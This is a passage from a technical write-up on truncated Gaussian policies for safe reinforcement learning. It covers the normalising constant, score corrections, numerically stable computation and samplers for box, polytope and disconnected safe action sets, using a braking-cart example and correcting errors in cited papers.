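$$\log\pi^{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=-\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}-\log\sigma-\tfrac12\log 2\pi-\log Z.$$

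At $a=-0.6$, the base log-probability is $-0.946$. Subtracting $\log Z=-1.996$ gives a truncated log-probability of $1.050$. This positive value is valid because a density over an interval only 0.5 wide can exceed one.

The mean and variance follow from the averages $M_k$ of $\xi^k$ under the truncated density, where $\xi=(a-\mu)/\sigma$. The derivative of $\varphi(\xi)$ is $-\xi\varphi(\xi)$, so integration by parts links each average to an earlier one. *Notes for the truncated standard normal distribution*, a web page on how to program these formulas, gives the recursion

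$$M_{k+1}=k\,M_{k-1}+\frac{l'^{\,k}\varphi(l')-u'^{\,k}\varphi(u')}{Z},\qquad M_0=1.$$

With $k=0$ and $k=1$ this yields

$$M_1=\frac{\varphi(l')-\varphi(u')}{Z},\qquad M_2=1+\frac{l'\varphi(l')-u'\varphi(u')}{Z}.$$

For the cart, $M_1=-1.383$ and $M_2=1.986$. The truncated mean $m$, the variance $v$ and the entropy are

$$m=\mu+\sigma M_1,\qquad v=\sigma^2\,(M_2-M_1^2),\qquad \mathcal H=\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\log Z+\tfrac12 M_2.$$

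The entropy formula is the average of $-\log\pi^{\text{safe}}$, in which only the squared term depends on the action. Without limits on the action, $Z=1$ and $M_2=1$, so the formula reduces to the entropy of an ordinary Gaussian.

Finding the mode, or most likely action, doesn't require an integral. Truncation multiplies the density inside the interval by a constant, so the mode is $\mu$ if $\mu$ lies in the interval and otherwise the limit nearest to $\mu$.

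| | Base policy | Truncated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (m/s²) | 0 | −0.692 |
| Standard deviation (m/s²) | 0.5 | 0.135 |
| Mode (m/s²) | 0 | −0.5 |
| Entropy | 0.726 | −0.777 |

During training, the cart brakes at a mean of 0.692 m/s². A controller that executes the mode after training brakes at only 0.5 m/s², which leaves exactly the distance the cart needs to stop.

The uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any policy on this interval, $\log 0.5=-0.693$, so no policy that respects the limits can match the base policy's 0.726. The truncated policy's entropy is close to this maximum, but the policy still favours gentle braking. Its density is 4.5 times as high at −0.5 as at −1, and about 68% of its draws fall in the upper half of the interval. The entropy of an ordinary Gaussian depends only on $\sigma$, whereas the truncated entropy also depends on where the mean lies relative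 to the interval, so an entropy bonus during training also affects the mean.

### Drawing an action

The simplest way to sample is to draw from the base policy until an action falls inside the interval. This takes $1/Z$ draws on average, about seven for the cart, and the number has no upper limit. For an interval there is a better way, which Burkardt (2014), in *The Truncated Normal Distribution*, describes. It needs one random number $y$, uniform between zero and one, and the inverse of the cumulative probability:

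$$a=\mu+\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(l')+y\,Z\big).$$

The number $y$ is the share of the truncated distribution's probability that lies below the chosen action, and every $y$ from 0 to 1 gives a permitted action. If $y=0.5$, the argument of $\Phi^{-1}$ is $0.0228+0.068=0.0907$. The chosen action is then 1.336 standard deviations below the mean, so the cart accelerates at −0.668 m/s².

Because the formula is smooth, it also provides a pathwise gradient, which SAC needs. Holding $y$ fixed and differentiating gives

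$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial\mu}=1-\frac{(1-y)\,\varphi(l')+y\,\varphi(u')}{\varphi(\xi)}.$$

For an ordinary Gaussian this derivative is 1, since the action moves with the mean. For the truncated Gaussian it is 0.094 at $y=0.5$ and falls to zero at both limits, because the limits don't move with the mean. Averaged over $y$, the derivative equals $v/\sigma^2$, or 0.073 for the cart, so raising the network's mean by 0.1 raises the average executed acceleration by only about 0.007. When most of the distribution is outside the safe set, the network has little influence on what the cart does, so learning from the critic's gradient is slow.

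### Several independent components

Most robots have several motors, so $a$ is a vector with components $a_1,\dots,a_n$. The formulas carry over if the base policy draws the components independently and the safe set is a box, meaning that each component has its own interval $[l_i,u_i]$. The truncated density is then a product of one-dimensional ones, and logarithms turn products into sums:

$$Z=\prod_{i=1}^n Z_i,\qquad \log\pi^{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\sum_{i=1}^n\log\pi_i^{\text{safe}}(a_i\mid s),\qquad \mathcal H=\sum_{i=1}^n\mathcal H_i.$$

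A program draws each component separately, with its own $y_i$, and finds the mode by moving each $\mu_i$ to the nearest point of its interval.

Suppose the cart has a second motor for sideways motion, with the same base policy and a safe interval from −1 to 1. That interval contains 95.4% of the second Gaussian's probability, so $Z=0.136\times0.954=0.130$. For the action $(-0.6,\,0.3)$, the truncated log-probability is $1.050-0.359=0.691$, and the joint entropy is $-0.777+0.566=-0.211$.

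A program should add the values of $\log Z_i$ rather than multiply the $Z_i$, because the product can be very small even when no single component is extreme. Ten components like the cart's first one give $Z\approx2\times10^{-9}$. $Z$ no longer factorises if the network outputs correlated components, or if the limit on one motor depends on another, as with the drone whose two thrusts had to stay close together.

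### The score

The score of the truncated policy is the gradient of its log-probability:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{\text{safe}}_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta(s).$$

In a given state, the safe set doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the gradient can move inside the integral that defines $Z$. Since $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$,

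$$\nabla_\theta\log Z_\theta=\frac{1}{Z_\theta}\int_{\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)\,d\tilde a=\int_{\mathcal A_{\text{safe}}}\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)}{Z_\theta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid s)\,d\tilde a.$$

The fraction in the last integral is the truncated density, so the second term of the score is the base score averaged over the actions that the truncated policy executes. This result holds for any safe set with positive $Z$ and any smooth base policy.

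For the mean of a Gaussian, the base score is $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2$ and its average over the safe set is $(m-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Subtracting the two leaves

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\mu}\log\pi^{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{a-m}{\sigma^2}.$$

The truncated mean replaces the base mean in the score. For the cart's action of −0.6, the base score is $-0.6/0.25=-2.4$, while the correct score has the opposite sign, $(-0.6+0.692)/0.25=0.366$.

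Suppose that an acceleration of −0.6 has a positive advantage. The base score lowers the network's mean from 0 towards −0.6, which makes −0.6 less likely under the truncated policy. Lowering the mean to −0.1, for example, raises the base density at −0.6 by 25% but raises $Z$ by 29%, so the truncated density at −0.6 falls by about 4%. This happens because lowering the mean increases the density of hard braking near −1 by a larger factor than the density at −0.6. The average permitted acceleration is −0.692, so −0.6 is relatively gentle braking, and raising the mean makes gentle braking more frequent. Raising the mean to 0.1 increases the log-probability of −0.6 from 1.050 to 1.085, even though the mean is then further from −0.6 and further outside the safe set.

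The same reversal affects every action between the truncated mean and the upper limit, and 55% of the actions this policy executes fall in that range. In the sideways direction, the interval is symmetric around $\mu$, so $m=\mu$ and the correction is zero.

The harm from using the base score depends on the rest of the training method. The correction $\nabla\log Z$ is the same for every action in a state. By definition, the advantages in a state average to zero over the policy that acts, so with exact advantages the correction cancels out of the average policy gradient, even though it reverses the contribution of individual actions. In practice, a network estimates the advantages. If its estimates are all too high by 0.1 in this state, the error adds $0.1\times(-2.77)$ to the uncorrected gradient for the mean and nothing to the corrected one. The correction also doesn't cancel in PPO's ratio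 after the first update on a batch, or in the entropy terms in either method.

Using the base score also makes the gradient noisier. Over the actions the cart executes, the mean square of the base score is 7.9, against 0.29 for the correct score. In their paper on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures of uncorrected training. One is that a gradient without $Z$ may point in the wrong direction, as it does for −0.6. The other is that truncation often produces actions with a very low base probability, which lead to small gradients. The second explanation is wrong for the mean of a Gaussian, where such actions lead to larger gradients because the base score grows with the distance from the mean.

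That paper also has a misprint. Where it states the problem of computing the log-probability, it gives the second term of the gradient as $\nabla_\theta Z$ instead of $\nabla_\theta\log Z$. Proposition 4 of the 2024 paper by Stolz and colleagues has the correct term. The later paper's own approximation in effect uses the correct term too, since it subtracts $\log Z$ from the log-probability. The two terms differ by a factor of $1/Z$. For the cart, the printed formula gives $-2.4+0.376=-2.02$, which removes only a small part of the error and leaves the sign wrong.

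The network usually outputs the standard deviation as well. The base score for $\sigma$ is $\big((a-\mu)^2-\sigma^2\big)/\sigma^3$, and subtracting its average over the safe set gives

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\sigma}\log\pi^{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{(a-\mu)^2-\sigma^2M_2}{\sigma^3}.$$

An ordinary Gaussian should widen if a good action is more than one standard deviation from the mean. For the truncated policy, the threshold is the root-mean-square distance of the permitted actions from that mean, $\sigma\sqrt{M_2}$, which is 0.705 for the cart. The action −0.6 is 1.2 standard deviations from the mean but within this threshold, so truncation also flips the sign of its score for $\sigma$, from 0.88 to −1.09. A narrower Gaussian falls off more steeply across the safe interval, which shifts probability towards the upper limit. If the network outputs $\log\sigma$, as many do, the derivative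 with respect to $\sigma$ must be multiplied by $\sigma$.

Evidence from outside reinforcement learning also suggests that $\log Z$ belongs in the training objective. *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics* (2023) trained networks to predict how many steps a planning problem still requires, given a proven lower bound on that number. One version fitted an ordinary Gaussian and replaced any prediction below the bound with the bound itself. Another fitted a truncated Gaussian, with $\log Z$ in the loss. When the networks predicted both parameters from scratch, the truncated version had a lower squared error in all four problem domains, for example 5.65 against 13.37 in one and 9.70 against 18.79 in another. The advantage shrank, and in one domain vanished, when the networks only had to correct an estimate that was already good. This resembles the case where $Z$ is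 close to one and including $\log Z$ hardly matters.

### When the mean is far outside the interval

The correct score can move the mean far outside the safe set. If the best permitted action is the upper limit, its score $(u-m)/\sigma^2$ is positive for every value of the mean, because the average action $m$ is always below the limit. The cart's score for −0.5 is 0.766 when the mean is 0 and 0.179 when the mean is 5. Far above the interval, the score is roughly one divided by the distance from the mean to the limit, so it continues to raise the mean, but more and more weakly.

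This problem arose in the planning study, where the target was sometimes exactly the lower bound. The networks learned to output means such as −100, which concentrated the whole distribution near the bound. The researchers lowered the bound by 0.1 so that no target lay on it. That isn't an option with a safe action set, because the wider interval would include unsafe actions. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control*, warn of unstable gradients when the mean is outside the limits and design their policy to keep it inside the interval.

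The calculation can fail even when the mean is small, because failure depends on how many standard deviations the mean is from the interval. Suppose the cart's mean stays at 0 while training narrows $\sigma$ to 0.025. The limit of −0.5 is then 20 standard deviations away, and $Z$ is about $2.8\times10^{-89}$. Neural networks usually run in single precision, a number format whose smallest positive value is about $10^{-45}$, so the program stores $Z$ as zero. The log-probability becomes infinite, and the gradient usually becomes "not a number", which spreads to all the weights in the next update. In double precision, which uses twice as many bits, the failure starts at about 38 standard deviations.

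Adding a small constant such as $10^{-8}$ to $Z$ prevents the infinity but hides the error. The sum is practically constant, so its gradient vanishes and the program returns the base score. For the action −0.501, that score is −802 instead of the correct 0.39.

If the interval is above the mean, the subtraction fails much earlier, because both cumulative probabilities are close to one. *Notes for the truncated standard normal distribution* gives the example of an interval from 9 to 9.5 standard deviations, which has probability $1.1\times10^{-19}$. In double precision, $\Phi(9.5)-\Phi(9)$ is exactly zero. Since the bell curve is symmetric, the program can instead compute $\Phi(-9)-\Phi(-9.5)$, which subtracts two tiny numbers and preserves their significant digits.

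Reflection doesn't help once the tail probabilities themselves are too small to store. Their logarithms, however, are ordinary numbers, and numerical libraries compute them directly. In SciPy, a library for Python, the function is called `log_ndtr`. Magland (2026), in *Computing the entropy rate of a quantized stationary Gaussian process*, gives a complete recipe, developed for a simulation that evaluates thousands of such intervals at every step. If $l'+u'>0$, the program first replaces the pair $(l',u')$ by $(-u',-l')$. It then computes

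$$\log Z=\log\Phi(u')+\log\big(1-e^{x}\big),\qquad x=\log\Phi(l')-\log\Phi(u').$$

Computing the last logarithm directly as $\log(1-e^x)$ loses digits when $x$ is close to zero or $e^x$ is tiny. Magland uses `log(-expm1(x))` for $x>-\log2$ and `log1p(-exp(x))` otherwise. For the narrow cart policy, this gives $\log Z=-203.9$. The base log-probability of −0.501 is −198.0, and subtracting $\log Z$ from it gives a moderate 5.9.

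The gradient needs the same treatment, because the formulas for $M_1$ and $M_2$ divide one tiny number by another. *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions* (2026), which truncates Gaussians for a different purpose, computes such a ratio as the exponential of a difference of logarithms. For an interval, this gives

$$M_1=e^{\log\varphi(l')-\log Z}-e^{\log\varphi(u')-\log Z}.$$

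For the narrow policy, $M_1$ is −20.05 and the truncated mean is −0.5012. If $l'$ and $u'$ were swapped in an earlier reflection, this formula must still use the original values, or the sign of $M_1$ will be wrong. When a program chooses between formulas with a conditional, many automatic differentiation tools also differentiate the discarded branch, and an infinity there can contaminate the result. The program should therefore replace the inputs to the unused branch with harmless numbers before evaluating it.

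Even logarithms lose accuracy eventually. At 1,000 standard deviations, both log-probabilities are around −500,000, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are 0.03 apart. A better formula cancels the large exponents before any rounding takes place. It uses the scaled complementary error function, $\text{erfcx}(x)=e^{x^2}\,\text{erfc}(x)$, which most mathematical libraries include and which shrinks only as $1/x$. For $0\le l'<u'$, the density in standard units, at $\xi$ standard deviations from the mean, is

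$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{(l'^2-\xi^2)/2}}{\text{erfcx}(l'/\sqrt2)-e^{(l'^2-u'^2)/2}\,\text{erfcx}(u'/\sqrt2)}.$$

Dividing by $\sigma$ gives the density of the action. *Notes for the truncated standard normal distribution* tests the formula at the near end of an interval from 39 to 40 standard deviations from the mean and obtains the correct value, 39.03. Computing the differences of squares as products, for example $(l'-\xi)(l'+\xi)/2$, reduces rounding error when the squares are large and almost equal.

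Very narrow intervals cause a separate problem that none of these steps solves. As the safe set shrinks towards a single action, $\Phi(l')$ and $\Phi(u')$ become nearly equal wherever the mean is. For an interval $10^{-7}$ standard deviations wide near the centre of the curve, $Z$ is about $4\times10^{-8}$, and single-precision numbers of the size of $\Phi$ there are $3\times10^{-8}$ apart, so the difference is mostly rounding error. The curve is practically straight over such a short distance, and its height at the midpoint times the width gives

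$$Z\approx(u'-l')\,\varphi\Big(\frac{l'+u'}{2}\Big).$$

With a width of 0.01 and a midpoint 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, the relative error is about five in a million. The approximation also requires the product of the width and the midpoint's distance from the mean to be small, because otherwise the density changes too much across the interval.

Sampling fails in the same places as the log-probability. If $Z$ rounds to zero, every $y$ yields the same action, or an infinite one. Magland's recipe carries out the whole inverse-CDF draw in logarithms. After any reflection, it finds the $w$ for which

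$$\log\Phi(w)=\log\big(e^{\log\Phi(l')}+e^{\log y+\log Z}\big),$$

using a library routine for the logarithm of a sum and another, `ndtri_exp`, for the inverse. It then undoes the reflection and clips the result to the interval. Clipping matters for a hard constraint, because the last step, $a=\mu+\sigma w$, can subtract two nearly equal numbers and round to an action just above the limit. *Positive, monotone, and convex Gaussian process regression with Laplacian eigenfunctions* reduces that error by computing how far the draw lies from the limit and adding this distance to the limit itself.

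Library functions handle some of this, but their conventions differ. According to its documentation, JAX, a numerical library often used for machine learning, takes the limits of its truncated Gaussian in standard deviations. For the cart's first policy, these are −2 and −1. A programmer who passes −1 and −0.5 instead, together with the standard deviation of 0.5, gets a distribution on the interval from −0.5 to −0.25, where practically every action leads to a crash. The density formula on the same documentation page omits the division by $Z$. SCOPE-RL's *scope_rl.policy.head.TruncatedGaussianHead*, a class for truncated Gaussian policies, takes the limits in the action's own units, but only once, when the program creates the policy, so it suits fixed motor limits but not a safe set that changes with the state. The cart's values can be used to test any such function quickly. With mean 0, standard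 deviation 0.5 and limits −1 and −0.5, the log-probability of −0.6 should be 1.050 and its derivative with respect to the mean should be 0.366.

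## Sampling and normalising when the safe set is not a box

The interval formulas no longer apply when the limit on one motor depends on another. For the drone with two coupled thrusts, the safe action set is a polytope with slanted faces. A program can still draw actions from the truncated policy on such a set, but in general it can only estimate the normalising constant $Z$.

Suppose two action components must each lie between −1 and 1 and their sum must not exceed zero. The sum constraint cuts the square $[-1,1]^2$ along a diagonal, leaving the triangle with corners $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The base policy draws each component independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

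### Why Z has no formula

On a box, the integral for $Z$ splits into a product because the limits of each component are constants. On the triangle, the upper limit of $a_2$ is $-a_1$, so the integral over $a_2$ leaves a function of $a_1$ behind:

$$Z=\int_{-1}^{1}\varphi(a_1)\,\big[\Phi(-a_1)-\Phi(-1)\big]\,da_1.$$

Integrals of this kind generally have no closed form. In this example, the Gaussian gives both halves of the square the same probability, so $Z$ is half of $0.683^2$, or 0.233. If the mean moves to $(0.3, 0)$, the halves no longer have equal probability. Each further dimension adds another nested integral. Correlated components cause the same difficulty even on a box, because the change of variables that removes the correlation also slants the box's faces.

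Cubature evaluates the density at chosen points and takes a weighted sum of the values. It is accurate in two or three dimensions, but the number of evaluations grows exponentially with the dimension. A grid with ten points per dimension has 100 points in two dimensions and a million in six.

Monte Carlo integration estimates $Z$ as the share of $N$ actions drawn from the base policy that are safe. The relative standard error is $\sqrt{(1-Z)/(NZ)}$, so reducing it to 1% takes about 33,000 draws for the triangle and 990,000 if $Z=0.01$. Training would need a separate estimate for every state in a batch, and new estimates whenever the weights change. Automatic differentiation also gives no usable gradient of this estimate, because a tiny change in the weights usually moves no draw across the boundary.

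### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling draws from the base policy until an action is safe, and it works for sets of any shape. The accepted action has exactly the truncated distribution. The program only has to test whether an action satisfies all the inequalities, so it does not need the value of $Z$. The average number of draws is $1/Z$, which is 4.3 for the triangle and 7.4 for the cart.

The average is not enough to judge whether a controller can act on time, because it doesn't show how likely long runs of failures are. The probability of $k$ failures in a row is $(1-Z)^k$. For 100 failures, this is less than one in a million for the cart, but 37% at $Z=0.01$.

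Given a box that contains the safe set, a program can reject fewer proposals by drawing each one from the base policy truncated to that box, one component at a time with the inverse-CDF formula. It still rejects proposals outside the safe set. The accepted actions have the same distribution as before, but the acceptance probability rises from $Z$ to $Z/Z_{\text{box}}$. For the triangle, it rises from 23% to 50%.

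The gain is much larger when the mean is far outside the safe set. With a mean of $(3,-3)$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the triangle's $Z$ is $5\times10^{-10}$. Ordinary rejection would take two billion draws on average per accepted sample, while proposals from the square are accepted half the time. Box proposals help less if the set fills only a small part of its box. The drone's strip of permitted thrusts covers only 11% of the square around it, and in many dimensions the share can be far smaller.

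### Hit-and-run

Hit-and-run needs no rejections. It is a random walk that starts at a point $x$ inside the safe set and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a direction $d$ uniformly at random.
2. Find the chord, meaning the part of the line $x+td$ that lies in the set. Each face $g^\top a\le b$ of a polytope limits $t$ through $t\,g^\top d\le b-g^\top x$.
3. Draw $t$ from the base density along the chord and move to $x+td$.

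For a Gaussian policy, the density along any line is Gaussian. With independent components, $t$ has variance $1/\sum_i (d_i^2/\sigma_i^2)$, and its mean is that variance times $\sum_i d_i(\mu_i-x_i)/\sigma_i^2$. The third step therefore draws from a Gaussian truncated to an interval, which the program can already do.

Suppose the walk on the triangle is at $(-0.5,-0.5)$ and the sampled direction is $(0.6,0.8)$. The lower limit on $a_2$ gives $t\ge-0.625$, and the diagonal gives $t\le0.714$. The other faces are further away. Before truncation, $t$ has mean 0.7 and variance 1 along this line. The uniform random number $y=0.5$ then gives $t=0.173$, and the walk moves to $(-0.40,-0.36)$.

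Every point of the walk is safe, because a chord of a convex set stays inside the set. However, each new point depends on the previous one, so the walk must continue until the starting point has almost no effect. In *Excluding the Irrelevant*, Stolz and colleagues take $n^3$ steps per action in $n$ dimensions, or eight steps for two motors and 216 for six. For a polytope, each step also has to check every face, so the total work grows faster than cubically. Truncation was too slow for their test on a walking robot with six motors, so they left it out.

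No theorem supports stopping the hit-and-run walk after exactly $n^3$ steps. Both truncation papers cite *Hit-and-Run from a Corner* (Lovász and Vempala, 2005), whose result is for uniform and exponential densities. Their companion paper, *Fast Algorithms for Logconcave Functions*, covers every density whose logarithm is concave, which includes a Gaussian truncated to a convex set. It assumes that the distribution is not too elongated. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound then grows as $n^3$ if the walk starts from a random point whose distribution already resembles the target (a warm start), and as $n^4$ if it starts from a fixed point, such as the centre of the safe set. The constants in front are $10^{30}$ and $10^{31}$ respectively. In practice the walk converges in far fewer steps than these bounds.

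More recently, Zhang (2026) proved in *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* that about $n^2$ steps are enough for uniform sampling, up to logarithmic factors, if the set has been rescaled so that its spread is equal in all directions. The proof extends to exponential densities, but it requires a warm start and doesn't cover Gaussians. The cubic step count may therefore come from the method of proof rather than the walk itself.

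The assumption about elongation matters for the drone, whose strip is about 2.5 long and 0.14 wide. Most random directions hit one of the long sides almost immediately, and only about 7% give a chord that could span half the strip's length. A walk of eight steps picks none of these directions 55% of the time, so it often ends near its starting point. The action is still safe, but its distribution differs from the one in the gradient formula. Stretching the strip to a rounder shape before the walk fixes this, but requires computing a suitable transformation for each state.

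### Combining the two samplers

In their later paper on truncated distributions, Stolz and colleagues try rejection first and switch to hit-and-run after $M$ failures. This makes the worst-case time known in advance and keeps sampling fast in states where rejection succeeds quickly. Samples accepted by rejection are exact, so a hit-and-run walk that stops before converging can distort at most a fraction $(1-Z)^M$ of the actions. With $M=100$, that is 37% at $Z=0.01$ and 90% at $Z=0.001$.

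They timed the three samplers on random Gaussians truncated to random polytopes in two to six dimensions. They built each polytope by cutting the box $[-1,1]^d$ with between $d$ and $4d$ random half-spaces. They report 6,000 distributions in total, although 1,000 for each of five dimensions makes 5,000. For each distribution, they measured the average time to draw ten actions. Hit-and-run had by far the highest median time but varied little. Pure rejection was usually fast but had extreme outliers. With $M=100$, the combined sampler removed those outliers and, in the lower dimensions, also had a lower median time.

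### Estimating Z with boxes

The same paper replaces the polytope with a box when it computes $Z$, because the formulas for a box are exact and easy to differentiate. The sampler continues to use the true set, so the replacement affects learning but not safety. The outer box is the smallest one that contains the safe set, and finding it takes two linear programs per dimension. The inner box is the one inside the set with the largest geometric mean of side lengths, which takes one second-order cone program (another standard convex problem). Since the inner box lies inside the safe set and the outer box contains it, the true $Z$ is between their values. The combined estimate interpolates:

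$$Z_{\text{comb}}=\Big(1-\frac{1}{2^{d}}\Big)Z_{\text{inner}}+\frac{1}{2^{d}}\,Z_{\text{outer}}.$$

In higher dimensions, a convex set tends to fill less of the box around it, so the outer box gets a smaller weight. The two boxes depend on the state but not on the network's parameters, so a program can compute them once per state and reuse them in later updates.

For the triangle, the outer box is the whole square and the inner box is $[-1,0]^2$. The gradient in the table is the derivative of $\log Z$ with respect to the mean of either component. Truncation subtracts this term from the score.

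| | Z | Gradient of log Z | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.233 | −0.311 | 0.67 |
| Outer box | 0.466 | 0 | 1.37 |
| Inner box | 0.117 | −0.460 | −0.02 |
| Combined | 0.204 | −0.197 | 0.33 |

The combined estimate of $Z$ is only 13% too low, but its gradient is 37% too small, so an accurate estimate of $Z$ doesn't guarantee an accurate gradient. The outer box gives no correction here because it is symmetric around the mean. An estimate that is wrong by a constant factor still gives the right gradient, because the logarithm turns the factor into an added constant, whose derivative is zero.

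Stolz and colleagues compared the three estimates of $Z$ with cubature on their random polytopes. The combined estimate had the lowest median error in every dimension, and the outer box had the highest error in more than two dimensions. But they divided the absolute errors by the average $Z$ for the dimension, so a large relative error in a tiny $Z$ hardly shows up. Relative errors matter because training uses $\log Z$. They also placed the Gaussian's mean within 0.5 of the polytope's centre in each component, whereas training can push it far outside the polytope.

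For the triangle, a mean of $(3,-3)$ and a standard deviation of 0.5 put most of the truncated distribution in the corner at $(1,-1)$, which the inner box doesn't reach. The inner estimate of $Z$ is then too small by a factor of 16,000, while the outer estimate is still too large by only a factor of two.

The weights in the combined estimate can also be very inaccurate. For example, when a six-dimensional cube is cut in half through its centre and a Gaussian with independent components is centred there, the true $Z$ is half the outer estimate. The inner box covers only one of the cube's 64 equal subcubes, and the combined estimate is 3.1% of the outer one, or about one-sixteenth of the true $Z$. The combined estimate's good results in the study came from polytopes with at least as many cuts as dimensions.

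The paper states that the entropy, too, always lies between its values for the two boxes. It cites a theorem about one-dimensional intervals, but the claim is false for polytopes. With the mean at $(3,-3)$ as above, the entropy is −2.72 for the inner box, −2.37 for the outer box and −3.06 for the triangle, so no weighted average of the two box values can give the right answer. The triangle's entropy is lower because its corner is sharper than the boxes' corners and concentrates the distribution in a smaller area.

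### Estimating Z and its gradient from samples

Averaging the base score over actions from the truncated policy gives an estimate of the gradient of $\log Z$ without requiring $Z$. On the triangle, the average over 16 independent actions has a standard error of 0.11, about the same as the error of the combined box estimate. With 100 actions, the standard error falls to 0.044. The estimate is unbiased if the actions are drawn exactly from the truncated policy.

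PPO also needs the ratio $Z_{\text{new}}/Z_{\text{old}}$. The same kind of sample gives an estimate of it, because the ratio is the average of $\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ over actions from the old truncated policy.

In *Integrals over Gaussians under Linear Domain Constraints*, Gessner, Kanjilal and Hennig (2019) estimated gradients from samples in this way. In a five-variable problem, the method took 0.7% of the time that finite differences took to reach similar accuracy. A harder problem, with 20 variables and a probability of $1.6\times10^{-4}$, took half a million samples and 325 seconds of processor time for an error of about 1%. This is far too slow to repeat for every state in a training run.

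To estimate $Z$ itself, they use a sequence of nested sets that shrinks from the whole space to the safe set. Each set has about half the probability of the one before, so a moderate number of samples is enough to estimate the ratio between them well. Summing the logarithms of these ratios gives $\log Z$. The method needs about $-\log_2 Z$ sets, which is about 125 in a 500-dimensional test with $Z=3\times10^{-38}$. Plain Monte Carlo would need about $10^{38}$ draws to hit the safe set once in that test.

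Genz's 1992 method handles one component at a time. For the triangle, it draws $a_1$ from the Gaussian truncated to $[-1,1]$, an interval with probability 0.683. The permitted range of $a_2$ is then $[-1,-a_1]$, with probability $\Phi(-a_1)-\Phi(-1)$. The product of the two probabilities is an estimate of $Z$. For $a_1=0.2$, the estimate is $0.683\times0.262=0.179$, and the average over many draws is 0.233. Reaching an error of 1% takes about 3,300 draws, a tenth of what plain Monte Carlo needs. The estimate is also a smooth function of the mean and standard deviation, so automatic differentiation works.

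### Samplers from statistics

Genz's draws don't follow the truncated distribution exactly. On the triangle, the method draws $a_1$ without accounting for how much room it leaves for $a_2$. *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (Botev, 2016) corrects this with an acceptance step that yields exact, independent samples. To keep the acceptance rate high, Botev's method first shifts the mean of each one-dimensional Gaussian, choosing the shifts that minimise the largest ratio of the target density to the proposal density. Finding these shifts is a convex problem with a single solution, and the method is known as minimax tilting.

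In one of Botev's tests, with 50 dimensions and $Z\approx2\times10^{-153}$, the sampler accepted 95% of its proposals. Acceptance was lower in other tests, at 12% in a 250-dimensional problem and a median of 5.5% for random correlations in 100 dimensions. The same shifts improve the estimate of $Z$. In 20 dimensions, Genz's method had a relative error of 37% and Botev's had 0.03%.

Two things limit the method's use for controllers. It allows at most as many constraints as dimensions, where a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity count as one. The actuator limits alone reach this maximum, so the triangle has one constraint too many. A program could apply the method to some of the constraints and reject samples that violate the rest, but the acceptance rate may then be low again. The method also has to find new shifts for every state and every policy update. Botev found this computation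 insignificant next to more than 100,000 evaluations of the estimator, but a controller usually draws a single action per state.

Elliptical slice sampling works with any number of linear constraints. The program first changes variables so that the base policy becomes a standard Gaussian. It then draws a new point $\nu$ from that Gaussian and forms the ellipse $x\cos\theta+\nu\sin\theta$ through the current safe point $x$. The angles at which the ellipse crosses each face have a closed form, so the program can list the arcs inside the polytope. It picks an angle uniformly from those arcs and therefore never rejects a proposal, however small $Z$ is.

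Like hit-and-run, this is a random walk that needs a safe starting point, and successive points are correlated. Gessner and colleagues kept only every second point, or every tenth while building the nested sets. They found that ordinary rejection was faster when about a quarter of the draws were acceptable. *A Fast, Robust Elliptical Slice Sampling Implementation* (Wu and Gardner, 2024) speeds up the search for the arcs by sorting the crossing angles, which takes time proportional to $m\log m$ for $m$ constraints, whereas earlier programs could take $m^2$. The new algorithm's simple structure also lets a graphics processor run thousands of walks in parallel.

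Finding the most likely action requires neither $Z$ nor a sampler. For a Gaussian with independent components, it is the safe action that minimises $\sum_i(a_i-\mu_i)^2/\sigma_i^2$, and finding it is a quadratic program when the safe set is a polytope. If the standard deviations differ, this action is generally not the safe action nearest to the mean. For example, if the mean is $(1,1)$ and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5, the nearest point of the triangle is $(0,0)$, but the most likely action is $(-0.6,0.6)$, where the density is 2.5 times as high.

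### Sets with gaps

A robot driving towards a pillar can pass it on the left or on the right, so its safe steering actions form two separate intervals. Stolz and colleagues approximate such sets with a union of $k$ boxes that don't overlap. If box $i$ has probability $Z_i$ under the base policy, the union has probability $Z=\sum_i Z_i$, and the truncated policy gives box $i$ probability $w_i=Z_i/Z$. To sample an action, the program chooses box $i$ with probability $w_i$ and then draws each component from the base policy truncated to that box. The action's log-probability under the truncated policy is its log-probability under the base policy minus $\log Z$, as before.

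If all the boxes lie inside the safe set and the program also samples from them, the log-probability is exact, but safe actions outside the boxes are never sampled. This works for convex sets too. Adding the boxes $[0,0.5]\times[-1,-0.5]$ and $[-1,-0.5]\times[0,0.5]$ to the triangle's inner box raises the covered probability from 0.117 to 0.174, compared with 0.233 for the whole triangle. However, the number of boxes needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the dimension.

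The formula for the entropy of a union contains a mistake in the paper. Proposition 2 gives it as $-\sum_i w_i\log w_i+\sum_i\mathcal H_i$, where $\mathcal H_i$ is the entropy within box $i$. The second sum lacks the weights, and the correct formula is

$$\mathcal H=-\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\log w_i+\sum_{i=1}^k w_i\,\mathcal H_i.$$

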